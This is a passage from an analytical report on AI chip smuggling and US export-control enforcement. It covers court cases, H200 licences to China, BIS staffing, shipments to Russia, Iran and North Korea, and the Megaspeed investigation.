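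American prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China, along with more than $300 million worth from Earthmade in Los Angeles. About $50 million worth from Houston also appears to have reached China. These total $860 million, or roughly 28,000 chips. If everything that Super Micro's intermediary bought went to China, the total rises to $2.85 billion, or 92,000 chips. Epoch's range for smuggled physical chips is 211,000 to about 1.1 million, so court cases cover between 3% and 44% of them, or between 6% and 20% of Epoch's median estimate. These shares assume a price of about $31,000 per chip. A price of $25,000, which fits several of the smaller cases, would raise them all by about a quarter.

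Epoch used the Super Micro indictment to build its estimate and assumed that about a quarter of diversion becomes known. The comparison partly reflects that assumption, so even this wide range isn't an independent measure of how well enforcement works. Some of the Earthmade servers may also have left after 2025.

Totals for smuggled chips can look more exact than they are. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives "roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers". That sum includes the full $160 million from the Houston case, although officers stopped much of it, and $3.89 million from the Tampa case, which is the money the group received. Dennis acknowledges that the figures measure different things. Seized chips are evidence of how much smugglers attempt, but they don't add to China's computing power. Adding the $510 million to the $2.5 billion would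 be a worse mistake, because the $2.5 billion already includes it.

### The chips China may buy legally

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million of these chips to Chinese buyers. By May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so in about five months BIS approved more computing power than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

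Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. With Baidu and BYD, they account for nearly a third of the approved chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February and quickly withdrawn them, and it listed them again in June.

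China seems to have received far fewer chips than BIS approved. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter ending in October, which would be about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each. In November, it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

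Beijing has also been restricting imports to help Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That many chips would be worth about $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the number is wrong.

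### Do legal sales discourage smuggling?

Smugglers profit because Chinese buyers will pay far more than the normal price for chips they cannot get legally. One broker charged $51,500 for chips that cost about $25,000 from the manufacturer. Legal supply should reduce that premium. Jack Burnham, an analyst at FDD, also sees the closed market as a motive for smuggling in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, but he recommends tougher enforcement.

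The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips were smuggled into China in the roughly three months after the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Epoch notes that black-market demand appeared to fall when the US lifted the restriction in July 2025. China then limited H20 imports, so it is unclear how long the drop lasted.

Licensed sales of the H200 would probably have a weaker effect on smuggling. The Financial Times found that buyers in those same months most wanted the newer B200, and Epoch thinks that B200s and B300s made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Chinese companies can't legally buy either. Licences would give companies that need H200s less reason to buy from smugglers, but companies that want the best available chip would have almost as much reason as before.

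FDD objects to legal sales because the H200 is far better than any Chinese chip. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, it makes little sense to chase 28,000 smuggled chips while approving the sale of 880,000 others. This is a strong argument against the licences, but a weak one for giving up on enforcement, because the most powerful chips are still banned. Quartz instead argued that the black market had made the debate over legal sales "largely academic". High black-market prices weaken that argument, because they suggest that smugglers can't supply everyone who wants chips.

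Jensen Huang's case for selling to China is mostly about competition. He argues that keeping American companies out "only strengthens" Chinese chipmakers, according to the Korea Times article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Licensed sales also create more work for investigators. When no H200 could legally enter China, finding one there was good evidence that someone had broken the law. Now an investigator has to check whether that particular chip was sold under a licence. Licence applications can also list fake buyers. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, says two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, are "fake companies" used for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through them.

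### The staff at BIS

BIS is a small agency, and it has to check these buyers as well as look for smugglers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress current figures for its enforcement unit in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), when he was asking for more money. The figures for the whole bureau are from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
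|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The 299 positions include analysts as well as agents, and they cover every kind of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Kessler told Congress that his staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", although the unit has grown. In fiscal year 2025, it had a budget of $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) counted only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, although that may be a narrower category than Kessler's 25.

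For an end-use check, BIS officials can visit a buyer before approving a licence, or visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. More visits would help only if someone follows them up. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS often failed to follow up on post-delivery checks in China and Hong Kong. Managers had not made sure that anyone had carried out the checks still open in BIS's records. They also reviewed some completed checks late and did not use the results effectively against possible violators.

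A separate Commerce OIG audit of checks under the Russia and Belarus controls found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, recorded what inspectors saw and completed enforcement actions. BIS staff did not always open an investigative lead after a check produced an unfavourable rating. More money could pay for more inspectors, but some of these failures are basic management problems. BIS agreed with both recommendations in the China audit and with four of the six in the Russia and Belarus audit.

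### Paying informants

Smuggling on this scale requires many people, including warehouse workers, accountants and salespeople, and any of them might notice something wrong. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report it. The Senate passed the bill without objection on May 20, 2026.

The bill would require BIS to set up a secure online portal for tips and to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The rewards would come from fines for export violations, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). BIS would have to keep informants' identities confidential, and employers could not dismiss or harass them for reporting. Federal employees could not claim a reward for information they came across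 in their work. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, a sponsor, compares the scheme to the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays for tips about financial fraud.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction, or about $374,000 if that is higher. For $510 million worth of servers, the penalty could exceed $1 billion, and an informant could in theory receive between $100 million and $300 million. But the reward depends on what the government collects, and a shell company like Hao Global may have no money left to collect. The scheme would therefore give people the strongest reason to report large, solvent companies. It might do less to expose small brokers, or foreign firms that American officials cannot easily fine. Protection against dismissal would also be hard to enforce for a warehouse worker in Malaysia.

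The House received the bill on May 21 and held it "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee. That is the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April. For either to become law, both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. BIS would then need enough staff to investigate the new tips within 60 days. According to Kessler, it already can't keep up with the leads it has.

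## Chips for Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea are under the same US arms embargo as China, but there is far less public evidence of AI chips reaching them. Customs data point to one large shipment to Russia. The Iranian cases described here involve other electronics, and the best evidence about North Korea's chips comes from papers by its own scientists.

### Russia: 1,111 servers from a drug company

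Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues found the shipments in data from ImportGenius and NBD, two firms that compile trade records, for the Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024). Specifications for 998 of the servers listed Nvidia's H100 chip. This server model holds eight of them, so the 998 servers would have contained about 8,000. The servers cost $260,000 each on average and went to two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S. LLC, according to TechSpot.

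Eight thousand H100s is about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China, but roughly ten times the computing limit in the latest US rule on rentals.

According to Euromaidan Press' *Bloomberg* (2024), Shreya's founders set it up in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines, and it began shipping technology in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Decoder reports that it borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank, between 2011 and 2013. The servers reached India from Malaysia, according to Wccftech. A supplier that compared the order with the buyer's usual business, as Avellar recommends, would have had reason to ask why a drug company needed $300 million worth of AI servers.

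Customs declarations usually name the exporter, the buyer, the product and its value, so an investigator with access to them can search for a particular server and see who sent it where. The declared value also helps check the description. Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case imply about $250,000 for an eight-chip server, close to what Shreya declared, so the paperwork probably described real, fully equipped machines. But the records end with two trading companies and don't show who uses the servers or whether anyone has connected them into one cluster. Wccftech repeats a claim that Russia is using the computing power for military purposes, which may be true, but export records can't confirm it.

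The method also depends on exporters describing their goods accurately. India considers the exports legal, so Shreya had little reason to disguise them. In Houston, Hsu's shipping papers called his chips "Computer Servers", so a search for "H100" would have missed them. If a later year had no matching records, that would therefore be weak evidence that shipments to Russia had stopped.

Wccftech calls the trade a clear violation of both American and EU law. It probably does violate American law, because US rules also cover re-exports. But EU sanctions don't normally bind an Indian company trading outside the EU.

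Nordsint (2026) and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, combined undercover conversations with customs data in a joint investigation of Chinese drone parts. Nordsint posed as a Russian buyer and told manufacturers that the parts were for military use, while The Insider looked up the same companies' transactions. The conversations provided evidence of whether manufacturers would knowingly sell parts for military use, which customs data alone can't provide. Investigators could try the same approach with sellers of AI servers.

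Reporters may not have looked hard for such servers more recently. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) covers smuggling to China and Russia, but all its AI-chip cases concern China. Its evidence on Russia concerns the cheap, common chips in missiles and drones. Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them from the United States. David Rybicki, a lawyer Gerut interviewed, said that controlled goods typically reach Russia or China through a third country such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. He also said that investigations take years and that the top priority is "anything with a China nexus". Court records are therefore a poor measure of Russia's share of the trade.

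### Iran: a satellite and sixteen chips

American cases against Iranian buyers are little help in estimating how many AI chips reach Iran. In May 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that had allegedly impersonated small American businesses to buy equipment for Iran's defence ministry, according to Kurdistan24's *Washington Unmasks Iranian Network Allegedly Defrauding U.S. Tech Firms*. The goods included spectrum analysers, which measure radio signals, as well as encryption software and network security hardware. Front companies in Dubai allegedly forwarded the shipments to Iran. A US Department of Justice indictment alleges that the defendants conspired in 2014 and 2015 to buy amplifiers, transistors and converters for drones. If the allegations are true, Iran has buying networks that could also seek AI chips, but the cases don't establish that any have arrived.

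In December 2026 CNBC linked Nvidia chips to Iranian attacks on American bases, using documents gathered by Tesari, a private intelligence firm. The link involves a satellite called TEE-01B. *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026), published in the Financial Times, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought it from China and gained access to ground-control stations run by a Chinese company. According to NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite Iran Used*, leaked Iranian military documents date the purchase to September 2024 and describe images of American bases taken before and after Iranian strikes in March 2026. China's foreign ministry denied the report. Accounts differ on who built the satellite; Kharon says that a Beijing export broker, The Earth Eye, commissioned it from Chang Guang Satellite Technology.

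Chang Guang also develops AI for analysing satellite images. *CGEarthEye* (2025) describes a family of such models trained on more than 15 million images. The work took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800s, according to Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran*. In a stock-market filing, Chang Guang called the technology essential to building a worldwide database of military targets.

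The research paper is good evidence that the company used these chips, and the filing is good evidence of a military purpose, but neither connects the model to Iran. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* notes that CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI, and that CGEarthEye does not run on satellites. The research paper also appeared ten months after the sale. Chang Guang could have analysed images for Iran on its own computers, but that is conjecture.

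The chips may have reached China legally. Nvidia designed the A800 for China, with slower connections, and could sell it to commercial customers there until the rules changed in 2023. Sales to military users were already illegal. Nobody has established when Chang Guang bought its chips, and Nvidia says its shipments followed the rules.

Even so, the case illustrates how an embargoed government could get around chip controls by buying analysed images from a company abroad instead of importing the chips used to produce them.

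### North Korea: chips named in research papers

The UN lost its main independent source of reporting on North Korean sanctions in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a newspaper column by Kim, cites the team's May 2025 finding that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence systems and electronic-warfare equipment. This is evidence of military trade between the two countries, but not of trade in AI chips.

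Research papers provide more direct evidence. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that a South Korean state institute examined papers North Korean scientists published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The scientists named Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-center chip; its GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. The scientists used the hardware for work such as neural networks, speech synthesis and intonation recognition. The institute thinks it may have come through second-hand markets or third countries, and says the papers don't show that North Korea has built large-scale AI infrastructure.

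A paper that names a card is evidence that its authors had access to at least one, but it doesn't show how many the country has. A secret military laboratory would also be unlikely to publish its equipment list. Errors can also appear when one outlet repeats another's report. Particle.news' *South Korean Report*, summarizing an earlier study by the institute, calls the gaming card an "RTX 2700", apparently a misprint for the RTX 2070.

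Research papers are better evidence of purpose than customs records. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a 2022 study in which North Korean scientists designed a wargame around reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by trial and error. The program earned rewards for winning the battle, landing a high share of its artillery shells on the enemy and surviving longer. Papers can also reveal foreign help. This matters because, as 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes, a UN resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea.

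In November 2026 North Korea demonstrated a chatbot called "Fountain of Wisdom", which refuses social and political questions (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). The state presents it as homegrown, but a demonstration can't show whether North Koreans trained the model from scratch or adapted one they had downloaded. Adapting one would need far less hardware. It would also fit past practice, since the country has often reused open-source software with minimal changes, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026).

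### Why the checks used for China work less well

In one respect, illegal exports are easier to identify in these countries than in China, where an H200 may now have arrived under a licence. An H100 in Russia is a much stronger sign of an illegal export, because the United States tightened its controls on Russia in February 2022, before the chip went on sale.

But an investigator first has to find the chip. American officials have carried out some end-use checks in China, but they can't expect to inspect a server room in Pyongyang or Tehran. The last practical chance to stop a shipment is usually in a third country, where officials may have no legal reason to act. When Shreya sent its servers to Russia, Indian customs officers would have seen a declared export that Indian law allowed.

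Older chips create another gap. Nvidia rated the fastest P100 at about 21 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 340. The RTX 2070's is roughly 1,000. Both are well below BIS's main threshold of 4,800. Sending either chip to North Korea still breaks US rules, because the embargo covers much more than powerful AI chips. But sellers can supply such chips to most other countries without a licence, so a second-hand card can be resold several times without anyone having to report where it went.

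### What a small cluster can do

Chip controls would work well against these countries if dangerous uses of AI required enormous clusters. Some do. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that developers typically train leading models on more than 100,000 H100s. Other tasks need very little hardware:

| Task | Hardware |
|---|---|
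| Train a leading general-purpose model | More than 100,000 H100s |
| Train Chang Guang's image-analysis models | 16 A800s for 150 days |
| Run a model with a trillion parameters | One server with eight H100s |
| Run a model with eight billion parameters | One RTX 2070 |

The last two rows follow from the size of the model. A computer needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, plus some working space. Operators often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte. At that size, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total.

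Training a leading model therefore takes more than a small cluster, so the claim that a small cluster is enough for harm is wrong in that case. Even Russia's 8,000 H100s would be less than a tenth of the number O'Gara and colleagues describe. They would still be a serious resource. Running as one cluster at 40% of their peak speed, they could in a little over five weeks perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties.

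The claim is much stronger for a specialized military model. One of Shreya's servers could in principle repeat Chang Guang's 150-day training run in about three months. 38 North describes how a developer could instead take a civilian model that recognizes objects from the air and train it further on pictures of military equipment, which requires less data and computing than starting from scratch.

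Running a downloaded model takes the least hardware, and the developer can't notice misuse and close the user's account, as it can when people use the model on its own servers. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that North Korean-linked IT workers were using commercial AI services for coding and to disguise their identities, according to Kim.

Genians, a South Korean security company, reported in August 2026 that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run AI models locally. The group could use them to search stolen documents without sending anything to an outside service, according to 24tv.ua's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ*. Genians also found Cursor, a coding assistant that normally relies on models hosted elsewhere, so the group probably still used outside services. Net.hr's *Nuklearno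 oružje nije više jedina prijetnja iz Sjeverne Koreje* reports that nobody could independently confirm Genians' findings.

A shortage of chips still limits how much work a country can do with a downloaded model. One server can answer a limited number of requests at once, so a campaign using thousands of AI agents would need many servers. Kim accepts that North Korea lacks the advanced chips, data and electricity to develop leading models, but argues that even limited AI can do serious damage as part of existing weapons or hacking operations.

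O'Gara and colleagues recommended concentrating on the largest developers, partly because evaluations suggested that the models of the time could give only limited help with large-scale attacks. Their examples of leading models were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers have since built much stronger ones. When a better model becomes available to download, a country can do more with the chips it already has, without importing new ones that customs officers could stop.

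## Megaspeed: inspecting a cloud company

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power. About 50,000 of its chips are reportedly missing, and Epoch AI's estimate takes them into account. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating whether some of the company's chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies that any did. By early December 2026, neither American nor Singaporean prosecutors had announced charges against the company or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

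### The largest buyer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It took its present name in March 2023. That year it joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority access to new chips, and named Alibaba as an "anchor partner", as GZERO Media reports. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* adds that its liabilities grew by almost as much, so it must have bought nearly everything on credit.

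By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. No other company in Southeast Asia had bought as much. At about $31,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy nearly 150,000 chips.

The ownership rule of November 2023 would have required US licences for such purchases if Megaspeed had an ultimate parent in China. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's parent on paper is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company that dates from October 2023. The timing may be a coincidence, and Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China.

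Company filings name only two officers, both Singaporean citizens. Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023. Yet Singapore's home affairs ministry said that at the time of an American inspection in June 2025, she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. The company says she left that August. A supplier that checked Megaspeed's entry in the company register in 2024 would probably have missed one of the people who ran it.

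### From a flagged transaction to the blacklist

The Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity by Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On June 24 BIS officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, and investigators interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in their joint statement of November 2026, which Business Today summarizes.

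Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Both claims could be true, because Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers, which then sell to the final customer.

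One such company is Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese firm that Washington blacklisted in March 2023. A New York Times investigation, published in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, traced more than $3 billion of advanced Nvidia equipment that Aivres exported to Southeast Asia and found that Megaspeed was among the recipients of Aivres' technology. This finding doesn't establish who supplied the November chips, but a chipmaker's "no sell" list will achieve little unless the server makers follow it too.

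On November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the check, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The six included Megaspeed's parent, several subsidiaries, and Alibaba's Apex Enterprise Solutions. All seven now need a licence for anything US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse it. The delay had annoyed people in the administration and Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about it publicly on November 13, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

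BIS could list the companies without proving smuggling. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and it named neither the chips nor the suspected recipients, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes. The listing is therefore weak evidence of what Megaspeed did. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

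### What an end-use check can find

Inspectors can check whether the serial numbers on a supplier's invoices match those on the customer's machines. They can also see whether the racks are running, compare electricity bills with the number of servers, and read the contracts and payment records of the people who rent the servers.

Even a company of Megaspeed's size need not take long to check. Its 150,000 or so chips would fill nearly 19,000 eight-chip servers, and an inspector who spent one minute on each would need about 39 working days. But a random sample is much quicker. Suppose a third of the servers are missing, which is roughly the share that a gap of 50,000 chips would imply. If the inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the invoices, the chance that all ten machines turn up is

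(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%

Small losses are harder to catch. If one server in a hundred is missing, the inspector has to look for about 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing.

This calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the machines. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia gave BIS an incomplete account of its business with Megaspeed in the months after the check. An inspector with an incomplete list could find every machine on it and never learn about the others.

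The serial numbers also have to be genuine. In 2024 Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Smugglers who expected a visit copied the serial numbers from servers they had bought and attached them to other machines, according to Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*. Five smugglers told The Information, a technology news site, that Super Micro's recent checks had not caught them.

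BIS officials also cannot force a foreign company to let them in, so they need the company's cooperation and usually the local government's. Their main leverage is the threat of blacklisting the company. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under President Biden, warned that foreign companies that stalled or evaded end-use checks would "face consequences", according to BIS. Megaspeed says it cooperated when it was inspected.

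A count also misses later deliveries. The 17,544 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported in November 2025 arrived five months after the officials left. Billing records identify the customer who pays for the machines, but not necessarily the one who uses them, because the paying customer may resell the capacity or share its passwords. Login records may show only the address of an intermediary. The operator keeps these records, so a dishonest operator could alter them before handing them over.

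### Chips that never entered Singapore

A more basic problem for the officials who visited Megaspeed in June 2025 was that its servers were elsewhere. According to The Korea Times, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the chips Megaspeed bought "did not even enter Singapore" and were routed through it to other countries. The home affairs ministry explained that the companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singaporean market. In Singapore, the officials could examine Megaspeed's accounts and question its chief executive, but they probably had few or no servers to count. Neither government's account of the visit includes the results.

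Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, without a request from any foreign government. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, they first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the check. The US departments say BIS worked with Singaporean law enforcement on the check. Both accounts can be right if BIS asked for help at the last moment, but even then two friendly governments would have investigated the same company for four months without sharing information.

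The Singaporean police impounded Alice Huang's passport that day. They wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. They needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. They asked Super Micro, which gave "limited cooperation", and on July 7, 2025 they asked American officials to press the company. Singapore repeated the request several times from September onwards and says it has received little.

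In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. The ministry attributed this to a lack of information from the United States and elsewhere, according to Berita Harian's *MHA*. She received a stern warning and was banned from returning to Singapore because the police believed she had downplayed her role in Megaspeed. She left on February 26. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

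American prosecutors may have held back information to protect their own criminal case. That would be a good reason, but it left the police who had the chief suspect in their jurisdiction without the evidence to charge her.

Singapore's policy also limits its police, who can act only if someone breaks a Singaporean law, for example by lying to a supplier. The government does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, so a broker who openly sent a restricted chip to China might break American law without committing an offence in Singapore. Still, in February 2025 the trade ministry said it expected American companies such as Nvidia to comply with US controls and Singapore's laws, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Wong has since said he does not want smugglers to use Singapore as a "conduit".

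Malaysia is better placed to look for the servers. Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, rents data-center space there and can import AI chips without a permit. But under a July 2025 rule, it must declare and get a permit for any high-performance American AI chips it sends out of the country, and giving customs false information is a serious offence. The trade ministry says it has never issued Speedmatrix a permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Customs officers will have a simple case if they can show that the company exported such chips after the rule took effect. Earlier exports would be harder to prosecute because they didn't need a permit.

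### Smuggling, renting and lying

Reports about Megaspeed often run together three suspicions that involve different laws:

| Suspicion | Law it could break |
|---|---|
| Someone moved Megaspeed's servers to China | US export controls, and Malaysia's permit rule for exports since July 2025 |
| Chinese companies rented the servers in Southeast Asia | Generally none before the US rule of November 2026 |
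| Megaspeed made false declarations when it bought the servers | Singapore's fraud law, and possibly US law |

The evidence suggests that servers went to China, but it is incomplete. Unlike Epoch AI, later reports describe the gap of about 50,000 chips as a shortfall in the Megaspeed sales that Nvidia disclosed to the US government. If Nvidia left some sales out, the chips could still be in Malaysia.

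In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found in Chinese loan documents that Shanghai Shuoyao, one of Megaspeed's service providers, had offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. This is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and can't be shipped to China without a US licence. Shanghai Shuoyao had installed it at a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang. The reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made it, but Gigabyte refused to tell them who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

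Megaspeed had used pictures of the same Shanghai project in a 2024 investor presentation, without mentioning that it was in China. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent chips there. Gigabyte's sales records might show whether it did, or at least which company to ask next.

Reuters found more equipment in a credit registry run by China's central bank. Companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against as many as 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). The records don't show whether the chips were restricted or how they reached China. But one entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations per second per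 chip. That is close to the H100's 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and far above the H20's roughly 148 trillion.

If the entry is accurate and refers to 16-bit numbers, these servers didn't use H20s. They may still have been legal, because they could have used H800s, which calculated as fast as H100s and, like A800s, were legal to sell to Chinese companies until late 2023.

The evidence of renting is easier to explain innocently. Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. In 2024 it lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. A large customer might well finance a supplier this way. Renting in the region would not be unusual either, since Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the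 data-center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Proof that Alibaba's engineers were using Megaspeed's machines in 2025 would show only that they had a foreign cloud provider. It would also be slight evidence against smuggling, because servers in use in Malaysia had not been moved to Shanghai.

A buyer can make a false declaration even if no chip reaches China. If it tells Super Micro that servers will stay in Malaysia while planning to send them to Indonesia, the statement is false wherever they finally go. A buyer could also declare its plans honestly and later resell the servers to someone who smuggles them. In July 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged companies in other cases with allegedly making false declarations to Asus, Dell and Super Micro about the final users of servers, according to RANE's *Singapore enforcement action highlights AI chip transshipment risk*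 (2026). False declarations are probably easier to prove than smuggling, provided the supplier discloses what the buyer told it.

### Congress questions Nvidia

Investigators rely heavily on Nvidia's records, and in December 2026 Congress asked how the company had used them. Leaders of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

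Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion", although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. He testified that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said that Teter had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list but that he could not recall when he had found out, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

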